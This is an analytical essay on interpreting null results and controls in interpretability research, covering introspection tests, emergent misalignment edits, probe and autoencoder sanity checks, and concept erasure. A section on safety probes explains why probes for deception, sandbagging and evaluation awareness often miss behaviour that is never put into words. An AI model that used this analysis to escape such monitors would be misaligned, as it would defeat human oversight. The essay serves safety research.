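An AUC of 0.5007 therefore means that the models said yes about 14 more times in 10,000 when something had changed than when nothing had. This difference was statistically significant over 11,216 pairs of trials, but Ferrara treats it as negligible. Ferrara reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test passes, rather than choosing one. That margin is 0.11 percentage points of AUC at the 5% level and 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. Readers don't have to wonder whether the margin was picked for convenience, and they can compare the bound with the effect that would matter to them.

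The two positive controls rule out different explanations. The fine-tuned model, trained on 400 random directions and tested on 100 others, shows that the procedure can register a correct report. The linear probes show that the models' activations contained something to report. The probes made no errors on 48 vectors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, still far from chance. They also did better on later layers than at layer 16, where Ferrara made the change, so the signal was still there close to the output. But both controls tested only very strong signals, so they give little information about how the procedure would handle a weak one.

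The bound also has limited generality because, despite the many measurements, it rests on only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight models included only 10 to 94 complete pairs per model.

The bound covers only random error. Ferrara dropped pairs with unreadable answers. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change moves d′, another measure of discrimination, from 0.004 to −0.122. At a yes rate of about 30%, that shift is roughly two points of AUC, more than ten times the bound. The shift is negative because models gave unreadable answers more often after a change, so it isn't evidence that they noticed one. Ferrara points out that an estimate this sensitive to one scoring decision can't be read as a real ability.

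### The model that always says no

The weakest point of the study is that some models hardly varied their answers. In all 94 readable intervention trials and all 96 sham trials of the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed. The formula above then gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever information the model has. The standard error is also zero, so such a model passes an equivalence test at any margin.

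This also helps explain why the main bound is so tight. Ferrara's figures imply a standard error of about 0.0002, while the usual formula, which assumes that scores are rarely tied, gives 0.0039 for the same number of trials. Pairing the trials accounts for part of the difference, but much of it must arise because Qwen nearly always answered no and Mistral nearly always answered yes.

Ferrara also asked the models how confident they were. Qwen's confidence averaged 0.858 after a sham and 0.620 after a real change, and these confidence scores separated the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). As in the four-sentence example, the graded score contained information that was lost with a yes-or-no cut-off.

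The confidence result needs some caution. It was the largest of eight, although judging by its interval, it would survive a correction for eight tests. The interval itself is a bigger problem because it treats every trial as independent, when the trials came from only 24 benchmark questions, each used with two random seeds and two versions of the intervention. If the four trials for each question were perfectly correlated, the standard error would double and the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.80. Using the same questions in both conditions should narrow it again, so the correct width is probably somewhere between the two.

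Ferrara concludes that current open-weight models can't introspect on this kind of change, which goes further than the evidence. The study is strong evidence that two models give almost uninformative answers when simply asked whether something changed, which matters to anyone who planned to monitor models by asking them. It is much weaker evidence that the models have no access to the change. A better test would use a graded score, such as the probability the model gives to "yes" compared with "no".

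Nadaf requires every main measure to vary between examples and to be able to return the value that the rival explanation predicts. An answer that never changes meets neither requirement, so this rule would catch the problem in advance.

### When rows are not independent

Nadaf's study contains an equivalence result that weakened under closer analysis. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf tested whether editing a model's weights could remove a general tendency to misbehave without removing the ability to depict a bad character, for example in fiction. Nadaf calls this test a separability probe, but it uses no classifier.

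Nadaf found one direction for being a misaligned assistant and another for depicting a bad character. After removing from the first direction whatever it shared with the second, Nadaf deleted the remainder from the weights at three layers. Two scores, both based on the log-probabilities of fixed texts, measured the effect: the model's preference for misaligned answers (195 rows of data) and its ability to depict bad characters (120 rows). Selectivity is the drop in the first score minus the drop in the second, so a useful edit would have a clearly positive value.

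The selectivity was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 0.35. In standard deviations, the interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14, inside the ±0.4 range that Nadaf had fixed in advance as too small to matter. This looked like a bounded absence, meaning any selectivity had to be smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

But the 195 rows came from only 75 prompts, each paired with two or three alternative answers, and the 120 rows came from 24 items. When Nadaf repeated the analysis with prompts as the unit, the selectivity was −0.30 and the interval extended beyond the range. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was now also larger than 0.4 standard deviations. Nadaf therefore withdrew the bound and kept only the weaker claim that the experiment had found no selective effect.

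Nadaf's positive controls suggest that the range was too wide in any case. Comparing the two versions of the interval shows that 0.4 standard deviations is about 1.0 in the original units. When Nadaf deleted the whole misaligned-assistant direction, including the part it shared with the other direction, the preference for misaligned answers fell by only 0.42. An edit could therefore have had that full effect without harming the other ability, and its selectivity would still have counted as too small to matter. A researcher can avoid this by running the positive control first and choosing a margin well below its effect.

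### Reading a silent safety probe

Safety researchers train probes to detect deception and other harmful behaviour from a model's activations. When such a probe raises no alarm, the silence is a null result about a single case, and Bayes' rule shows how much it is worth:

P(deceptive | silent) = prior × (1 − catch rate) / [prior × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The catch rate is the share of deceptive cases in which the probe raises an alarm. Suppose that 10% of cases are deceptive and that the probe gives false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If it catches 80% of deceptive cases, then after silence the probability of deception is

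0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.02 / 0.911 = 2.2%

If it catches only 30%, the probability falls from 10% to just 7.3% (0.07 / 0.961). The false-alarm rate barely affects the result in either case, so how much a null result lowers the probability depends almost entirely on the catch rate.

Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, which are plentiful. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* sets the threshold so that the probe flags at most 1% of neutral chats, then counts how many deceptive responses the probe catches. But the catch rate depends on which deceptive responses the researchers test, and the easiest ones to collect often contain words that reveal the deception.

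*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The probes also did badly on models that the researchers had trained to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. These models are positive controls for the cases that matter most to a safety monitor.

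An AUC isn't a catch rate, but one can be estimated from the other by assuming that the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for both kinds of case. The last column applies the same 10% prior to each behaviour:

| Setting | AUC | Estimated catch rate at 1% false alarms | Probability of the behaviour after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC needed to catch 80% | 0.99 | 80% | 2.2% |
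| Sandbagging, unfiltered text | 0.89 | 28% | 7.5% |
| Bias, unfiltered text | 0.74 | 8% | 9.4% |
| Bias, never put into words | 0.58 | 2% | 9.9% |
| Sandbagging, never put into words | 0.51 | 1% | 10.0% |

Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so these catch rates are rough. Still, a null result from a probe with an AUC of 0.89 would be very weak evidence of absence, even though that AUC sounds good, and a null result from the probe in the last row would be no evidence.

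A negative result from a probe can even be misleading. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. At an AUC of 0.10, a probe ranks a malicious prompt below a harmless one 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a negative result could be evidence of malice. Probes can also rely on the format of the prompt. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes for whether a model recognises a test respond mainly to the layout of standard benchmarks and don't carry over to free-form prompts. A negative result on a free-form prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test.

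Repeating a null result doesn't make up for an unknown catch rate. Suppose a model is either deceptive in five separate conversations or honest in all of them, and the probe flags nothing in any of them. If the catch rate is known to be 80% and misses are independent, the probability of deception falls from 10% to about 0.004%. Now suppose the catch rate is equally likely to be 80% or, because the model never puts its deception into words, only 2%. One null result then lowers the probability to 6.2%, and all five lower it only to 4.8%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the kind of deception the probe rarely detects, so more readings from the same probe would barely reduce it.

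This is awkward for safety monitoring, because developers want to read activations mainly when the text reveals nothing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is interested in such monitors partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that, unlike linear probes, translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that the team doesn't yet find these monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

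## What can be concluded from a high score that explains nothing?

If a control scores as high as the real probe, the score is not evidence for the researcher's claim about the model, but the claim may still be true. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe two interpretability experiments that they judged to have failed, one because its high scores meant so little. Some of their conclusions go beyond what their tables support, and only one of the two failures concerns late layers.

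### The search for abstraction

Abdelhalim and colleagues tried two established methods to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog.

One method is to examine attention weights. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Researchers extracted the weights of every head in every layer, drew them as heat maps and as arcs between words, and compared the strongest links with the relations they expected. A head that gave "dog" a large weight while processing "Labradoodle" might be tracking what kind of thing a Labradoodle is.

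The other method, property inference, is a probe that predicts many labels at once. The labels come from lists of properties that people associate with words, such as "bird" for "raven". The researcher trains a regression or a small neural network to predict a word's properties from its vector, and takes good predictions as evidence that the vector encodes them.

Abdelhalim and colleagues concluded that the attention method failed because late-layer vectors no longer correspond to single tokens, and that property inference failed because its scores came from the structure of the data and the method, not from semantic knowledge. Most of the property experiments come from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), which describes them in more detail and interprets some of the results more cautiously.

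### Shuffled properties and the method's ceiling

The experiments used three lists. McRae has 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, and Buchanan has 4,436 words and 3,981 properties. Binder has ratings of 534 words on 62 dimensions such as taste and brightness. The mapping was tested on words left out of its training data, with these controls:

- **Shuffled properties.** Each word gets random properties, as many as it had before.
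- **Random numbers.** Every entry in the table of words and properties becomes a random number.
- **Ceiling.** The mapping predicts the properties from the properties themselves, so its input contains everything it needs.

The score for McRae and Buchanan is F1, which combines the share of the ten predicted properties that are correct with the share of the word's properties that appear among those ten. The score for Binder is a rank correlation.

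| List | BERT, real properties | BERT, shuffled properties | Random numbers | Ceiling, real properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The shuffled properties scored well above random numbers, but their scores were only 33 to 41% of those for the real properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the shuffled properties reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones.

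F1 is easier to interpret as a number of correct guesses out of ten. For a word with n properties, F1 equals 2 × correct guesses / (10 + n), and the average McRae word has 13.4 properties. The real score of 0.25 therefore corresponds to about 2.9 correct guesses, the shuffled score to about 1.2, and the ceiling to about 3.2.

The 1.2 correct guesses probably have nothing to do with BERT. If shuffling had made every property equally common, each guess would be right 13.4 / 2,526 = 0.5% of the time, and F1 would be about 0.005. The control's F1 of 0.10 suggests that some properties stayed much more common than others. A mapping could then guess the same ten common properties for every word. If each applied to 12% of the words, an average of 1.2 guesses would be right. The shuffled control is therefore a useful baseline for the real score, much as majority-class accuracy is for a classifier,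 and BERT clearly beats it.

The ceiling needs a similar explanation. Copying the input would get all ten guesses right for an average word, which gives an F1 of about 0.85. The regression can't copy, because it compresses its input to 25 numbers before predicting 2,526 properties. Rare properties also lower the ceiling. Herasimchyk and colleagues report that 67% of the McRae properties belong to only one word, so when that word is in the test set, the mapping has no training example of the property. But those properties make up only about 23% of word-property pairs, so compression is probably the bigger cause.

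A low ceiling makes raw scores hard to compare. BERT scores 0.25 on McRae and 0.18 on Buchanan, but the ceilings also differ, so the gap doesn't show that BERT represents the McRae properties better. Herasimchyk and colleagues are right to warn against such comparisons. But the ceiling doesn't show that BERT's vectors lack information about the properties. The real score covers 88% of the distance from the shuffled score to the ceiling on McRae, and about 75% on the other two lists, which suggests that the vectors carry nearly as much of the relevant information as this method can use.

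### Neighbours, categories and word lengths

Another measure is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the property list that are also its neighbours in the predictions. The shuffled scores were 0.19 on McRae, 0.02 on Buchanan and 0.19 on Binder, compared with 0.37, 0.18 and 0.56 for the real properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues call the shuffled scores "competitive", but they seem to be exactly chance. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves about 54 McRae words in each test set. If the neighbours come from that set, random guessing would score 10/53, or 0.19. The same calculation also reproduces the shuffled scores for Buchanan and Binder.

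Herasimchyk and colleagues call the shuffled figures low, and conclude that the mapping captures which words are similar but not their individual properties. If the vectors for "raven" and "crow" are close together and the training data lists "has wings" for "crow", the mapping can predict wings for "raven" even when no direction in the vectors stands for wings. This is a good reason not to infer a direction for a property from a correct prediction. It doesn't show that such a direction is missing, because vectors that did encode wings would also place "raven" near "crow".

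A further control replaced only the categories in the McRae list. "Raven" lost "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and gained three random categories, which could be "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building". F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and Abdelhalim and colleagues infer that the mapping is insensitive to what the words mean. But the raven's other properties stayed true and the score averages over all properties, so it is a poor test of whether a model represents categories. A researcher could instead score only the category predictions, once with the true categories and once with the random ones.

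The most striking control replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension. These numbers have nothing to do with meaning, yet BERT's vectors predicted their ranking with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that ties in the ranking are responsible. The mapping may also have needed to know very little about each word. Take three dimensions whose names have 4, 8 and 12 letters:

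| Word | Letters | Difference from 4 | Difference from 8 | Difference from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| raven | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| coffee | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The 12-letter name always comes first, so a mapping that gave every word the same ranking would do well. Rank correlation is therefore a bad measure here, and even the 0.74 for the real ratings is hard to interpret without the score of a mapping that predicts the average rating for every word. The neighbour measure depends more on differences between words, and on it the length control scored only 0.30 on Binder, compared with 0.56 for the real ratings.

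On McRae, a neural network's scores were much closer together, at 0.33 for the length control and 0.36 for the real properties. But length is also a real property of a word, and BERT's vectors may well encode it, so the high control score isn't necessarily a false success.

All of these experiments used BERT's layer 0, its input embeddings. The results show that scoring a probe with many labels requires care, but they are not evidence about late layers.

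### What the attention experiment shows

The claim about late layers is based on the other experiment, which compared each token's vector with its original embedding. Abdelhalim and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two had "dropped substantially" by the middle layers, but they give no figures. They infer that token identity is lost and that attention between late-layer positions therefore can't be read as a relation between words.

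A drop in cosine similarity shows that a token's vector has changed, but the token may still be recognisable. Suppose two tokens start with the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a layer adds (0, 0, 10) to both. Each token's cosine similarity to its own embedding falls from 1 to 1/√101, or about 0.10. But the difference between the two vectors is unchanged, so a linear probe can still tell the tokens apart perfectly. The few very large coordinates in many late-layer vectors can have a similar effect. A direct test would be to try to recover the tokens, as Brunner and colleagues did when they identified 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer.

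A weaker version of the claim is well supported. Attention mixes information across positions, so a large weight on "dog" in a late layer may reflect information about other words and doesn't by itself show a relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog".

Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. This is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks plausible, although the paper gives no measure of how structured the maps looked before and after. Some of the apparent structure may come from position, because a head that always attends to the previous word will often link an adjective to its noun. A researcher could measure this by counting how often each head's largest weight falls on the expected word, then repeating the count on the altered inputs.

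### Why a linear probe can succeed on random features

A probe can easily beat chance and shuffled labels if the vectors preserve the input in a rich enough form, even if they come from an untrained model. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why, using a standard result about random features.

Take one number z between −1 and 1, and suppose that the network never stores z itself but only wavy functions of it, such as sin(z), sin(2z) and cos(6z). A linear probe can still recover z almost perfectly:

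z ≈ 4/3 × sin(z) − 1/6 × sin(2z)

At z = 1 this gives 0.97, and at z = 0.5 it gives 0.499. More waves can improve the fit further. The waves can be random, because with enough of them some weighted sum will come close to any reasonably smooth function. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of random features. The number of features needed is proportional to the number of properties and inversely proportional to the squared error the researcher will accept.

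So a successful probe fits two very different representations. In one, the property accounts for most of what varies in the vectors. In the other, it is one of countless functions that a weighted sum can extract, and most of the variation has no linear relation to it. To distinguish them, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the prediction backwards, from the properties to the vector:

reverse R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the vector) / (total variance of the vector)

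Forward R² is the share of the properties' variance that a linear probe explains. Reverse R² is the share of the vector's variance that a linear function of the properties explains. For cos(6z), reverse R² is zero when z is spread evenly over the range, because the curve is symmetric around z = 0 and the best straight line through it is flat.

Suppose two coordinates of a vector store two properties exactly, M other coordinates are uncorrelated with those properties, and all the coordinates have the same variance. Forward R² is always 1, because the probe can give the extra coordinates zero weight. Reverse R² is 2 / (2 + M), which is 0.2 for eight extra coordinates and 0.02 for 98.

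They tested this in a simulation. They drew pairs of numbers, passed each pair through 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results to small neural networks with 1,024 outputs each. They left one network's weights random and trained the others to make the two original numbers linearly readable, some with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and some without.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
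|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | About 0.2 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The probe alone can't distinguish these networks. The random network's forward score was already close to 1 with only about 100 outputs. A linear function of the two numbers explains about 25% of the variance of the 256 cosines in its input, and the network's reverse score is close to that, so it apparently just passed on the information in its input.

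The weight decay result also shows that a low reverse score doesn't mean a network failed to learn the property. Both trained networks learned the same task and had the same forward score, but the one trained without weight decay could keep other variation in its outputs.

### Reverse prediction on real models

Pretrained image models fall between these extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues generated simple scenes with people and animals and probed the image model DINOv3 for their positions. Forward R² was 0.88 and reverse R² was 0.18. For a copy with random weights, forward R² was 0.33 and reverse R² was 0.02. Tuning the probe's penalty raised the copy's forward R² to 0.66, so the gap in forward R² between the two models depended heavily on how they fitted the probe.

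Reverse scores also need to be compared with their ceiling. With r properties, reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the vector's r largest principal components. On one set of scenes, this ceiling was 0.61 for DINOv3's 12 position properties, so its reverse score of 0.21 was 35% of the ceiling. The random copy reached 5%. For a single yes-or-no property such as tense, the ceiling is the largest component's share of the variance. If the variance of a 4,000-coordinate vector were spread evenly, the ceiling would be 1/4,000, and even a perfectly linear tense feature would have a score that looked negligible without this comparison.

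The test is also linear, so it gives a low score to a property that the model stores on a curve, like the days of the week on a circle. On two of three standard image datasets, the pretrained model had a lower reverse score than its random copy, even though a probe decoded the properties better from the pretrained model. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that the random copies had nearly all their variance in a few directions on these datasets, which raises the maximum score they can reach. They haven't yet applied the test to language models. In a transformer's late layers, the few coordinates with very large variance could dominate the result, so standardising the vectors first would be sensible.

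A high reverse score is therefore more informative than a low one. It shows that the property accounts for a large part of the layer's variation, which a high probe score doesn't show. A low reverse score leaves open whether the model has a small but well-defined direction for the property.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each vector from a few directions. Researchers hope that these directions, called latents, correspond to concepts that the model uses. Because an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, a language model usually labels them. It writes an explanation of each latent based on texts in which the latent is active. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the latent. The accuracy of these judgments is the latent's interpretability score.

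Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in the smallest. They also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different vector every time, and scores fell to near chance. The measure can therefore give low scores, but a model can get a high score without any training.

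Random networks probably score high because many of their latents respond to a single token. A latent that is active only on the word "dinner" is easy to explain, and a random network still represents different words differently. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. So the autoencoders did find something different in the trained models, especially in late layers, that the interpretability score didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained transformers.

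*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Its baselines fixed the latents' directions at random values, kept the directions close to random values, or fixed the latents' activation patterns at random values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
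| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are close, unlike those for shuffled properties. But one of the baselines let a direction move from its random starting point, as long as its cosine similarity to that point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller model tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a lot, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the measures than those of the fully frozen baselines.

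Their strongest evidence comes from artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. In this setting, an autoencoder could score well on reconstruction and still miss most of the features it was supposed to find.

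### Which claim the result defeats

An inference from a high score to a claim about a model needs a warrant, a reason to expect a lower score if the claim were false. A control that scores just as high removes the warrant. Suppose that a researcher gives even odds that training has taught a model to represent tense at layer 24, and that a score as high as the observed one would occur 95% of the time if it had. If such a score would occur only 5% of the time otherwise, the probability rises to 95%. If random networks show that it would occur 90% of the time anyway, the probability is

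0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The researcher has learned almost nothing about the model. The matching control hasn't lowered the probability that the model represents tense, so it is not evidence that the model fails to do so.

In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) probed a multilingual BERT to test whether its vectors distinguish 461 ambiguous image captions from 461 unambiguous ones. The probe scored above the 50% chance level, but a classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well. They rightly called the probe's result very weak, but their suggestion that the models don't encode ambiguity in an accessible way doesn't follow from it. Because word frequencies alone can produce about the same score, a model could get it whether or not it represents ambiguity well. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would need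 ambiguous and unambiguous sentences that use nearly the same words.

What a matching control rules out depends on what it keeps and what it removes:

| Control that scores as high as the real probe | What the real score then fails to show |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | That the vectors have any relation to the labels |
| Word frequencies | That the vectors add anything to the words |
| Same network with random weights | That training produced what the probe reads |
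| Autoencoder with random directions | That the trained autoencoder found the model's own features |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four causes of misleading explanations that need different remedies. The remedy for random error is more data or a correction for multiple tests. If no explanation of the chosen type fits well, the researcher needs another type. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, more data of the same kind won't help, and the researcher has to find a case where they predict different results. The fourth cause is a mismatch between measurement and claim. A probe that decodes sentiment measures whether sentiment is linearly readable, so a researcher who reports that the network computes sentiment is claiming something the probe didn't measure. The paper demonstrates this risk with a probe that predicts the sentiment of film reviews better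 than chance from a BERT with random weights.

A control score that matches the trained model's can refute a hypothesis about the model if the hypothesis is comparative. The hypothesis that layer 24 carries information about tense is compatible with any control score, but the hypothesis that training makes tense at least five points easier to decode at that layer predicts a gap of at least that size between the trained network and its random copies. If an equivalence test shows that the gap is smaller than five points, the second hypothesis is false for that probe, dataset and readout.

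By this standard, property inference on BERT's input vectors did better than Abdelhalim and colleagues concluded. The real properties scored clearly better than the shuffled ones on all three lists, so the vectors carry information related to the properties. The controls refute the stronger claim that a good overall score shows which individual properties the vectors encode.

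## What do null results say about what the model uses?

A failed probe shows only that the probe couldn't read a property from a layer. To find out whether the model uses the property there, researchers have to change the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes. They have found that models sometimes use information that probes read poorly, and that information probes read almost perfectly sometimes has no effect on the model's behaviour.

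### Readable and used

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. They then copied the vector at one shape's position in a picture of two shapes into the model's run on a picture of one. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes on such vectors decoded the count poorly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vectors didn't change the answer. At the last layer, copying couldn't have changed it, because a standard vision transformer classifies images from the CLS token alone. The study covers one model and 20 pairs of pictures. The low middle-layer probe scores may partly reflect too little data, since the probes apparently had 750 training examples for vectors with 768 coordinates.

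Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" with the verb hidden, and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". At every layer, a linear probe could predict from the noun's vector whether the noun was singular or plural. But removing this information from the noun's vector made BERT's answers worse only when it was removed in the first eight layers.

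The two studies supply an example of each combination:

| | The model relies on it | The model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to read** | A noun's number at the noun, BERT's first eight layers | The same number at the noun, BERT's last layers |
| **Hard to read** | The count at a shape's position, middle layers | A hidden verb's number at the verb, BERT's input embeddings |

In the last case there is nothing to read or use, because a hidden verb has the same input embedding in every sentence.

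### How to remove a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the best-known form of removal experiment. With one addition from Lasri and colleagues, the requirement in step 1 that the task depend on the property, it goes like this:

1. Choose a task that the model does well and can't do without the property.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors at one layer.
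3. Project the probe's direction w out of every vector h: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w
4. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and project out its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.
5. Run the rest of the model on the edited vectors and measure how much worse it does the task.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions removed instead.

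For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 7 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). The edit makes w·h′ equal 0 for every vector, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. Step 6 is necessary because almost any edit does some damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer. In their first test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was 94%.

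| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
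| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Both part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, because removing random directions did far less damage. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because each kind of removal left only 30 directions. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could decode them well.

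Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with how much the model relies on the property. This is a null result based on only six properties. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy when the property is removed is −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.84 to 0.78. Raw probe accuracy is a poor measure because always guessing the most common label gets 86% for names and 11% for grammatical relations. Using the probe's margin over that guess instead changes the correlation to 0.77. This figure isn't reliable either, partly because the drops depend on how many directions were removed, but the change shows that these data can't establish whether the two are correlated.

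### LEACE

Removing hundreds of directions destroys much that has nothing to do with the property. *LEACE* (2023) avoids this with a formula that needs no repeated training. It rests on a theorem: a linear probe can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. So it is enough to make the averages equal. For two classes whose averages differ by δ, the formula reduces to

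h′ = h − δ × v·(h − μ) / (v·δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The direction v is that of the best least-squares probe. The formula reads the property along v and subtracts it along δ, which changes the vectors less than any other linear edit with the same effect.

To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions. The older method removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common label. The older method hurt word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE hurt it most at layer 11, so the peak at layer 6 probably came from losing unrelated information.

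Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model in turn. Removing part of speech this way raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model would get by ignoring context and predicting tokens from their overall frequencies. Losing part of speech can't easily explain a loss that high, so the edits may also have produced vectors unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

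### Why removal can have no effect

If removing a direction has no effect, the researcher may have removed the wrong one. BERT stores grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs. When Lasri and colleagues removed the verb directions from nouns, the model's answers hardly changed, but removing the noun directions clearly made them worse.

A vector can also hold several copies of the same information. If the model uses one copy and the probe uses another, an edit based on the probe leaves the model's answer unchanged. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found such redundancy in BERT. The two halves of its vectors carried an estimated 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information, like bits) about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, while the whole vector carried only 2.7. They trained probes with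 random coordinates switched off, which forces a probe to use every copy. Edits based on these probes clearly changed the answers of a question-answering model that earlier work had found not to use syntax. Repeating the removal until no linear probe works, as in step 4, also removes linear copies.

Neither remedy removes nonlinear copies. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for present-tense sentences, while for past-tense ones it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate alone. But the past-tense value is higher 90% of the time, and a later nonlinear layer could use that. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that some linear scores can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the averages are equal. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers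 were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers must have recovered part of speech from something the removal missed.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separate probes to measure how complete such edits are. If an edit completely removes a property with two values, a probe should give each value a probability of 50%, for a score of 1. At BERT's last layer, the older method scored 0.33, so the probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average. An edit that used the same classifiers to push vectors to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.0. Canby and colleagues suggest that the older method may have scored low because no real sentence has a subject without number, so the probe was never trained on such vectors. Whether or not that explains the score, switching a property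 is a better-tested edit than deleting it.

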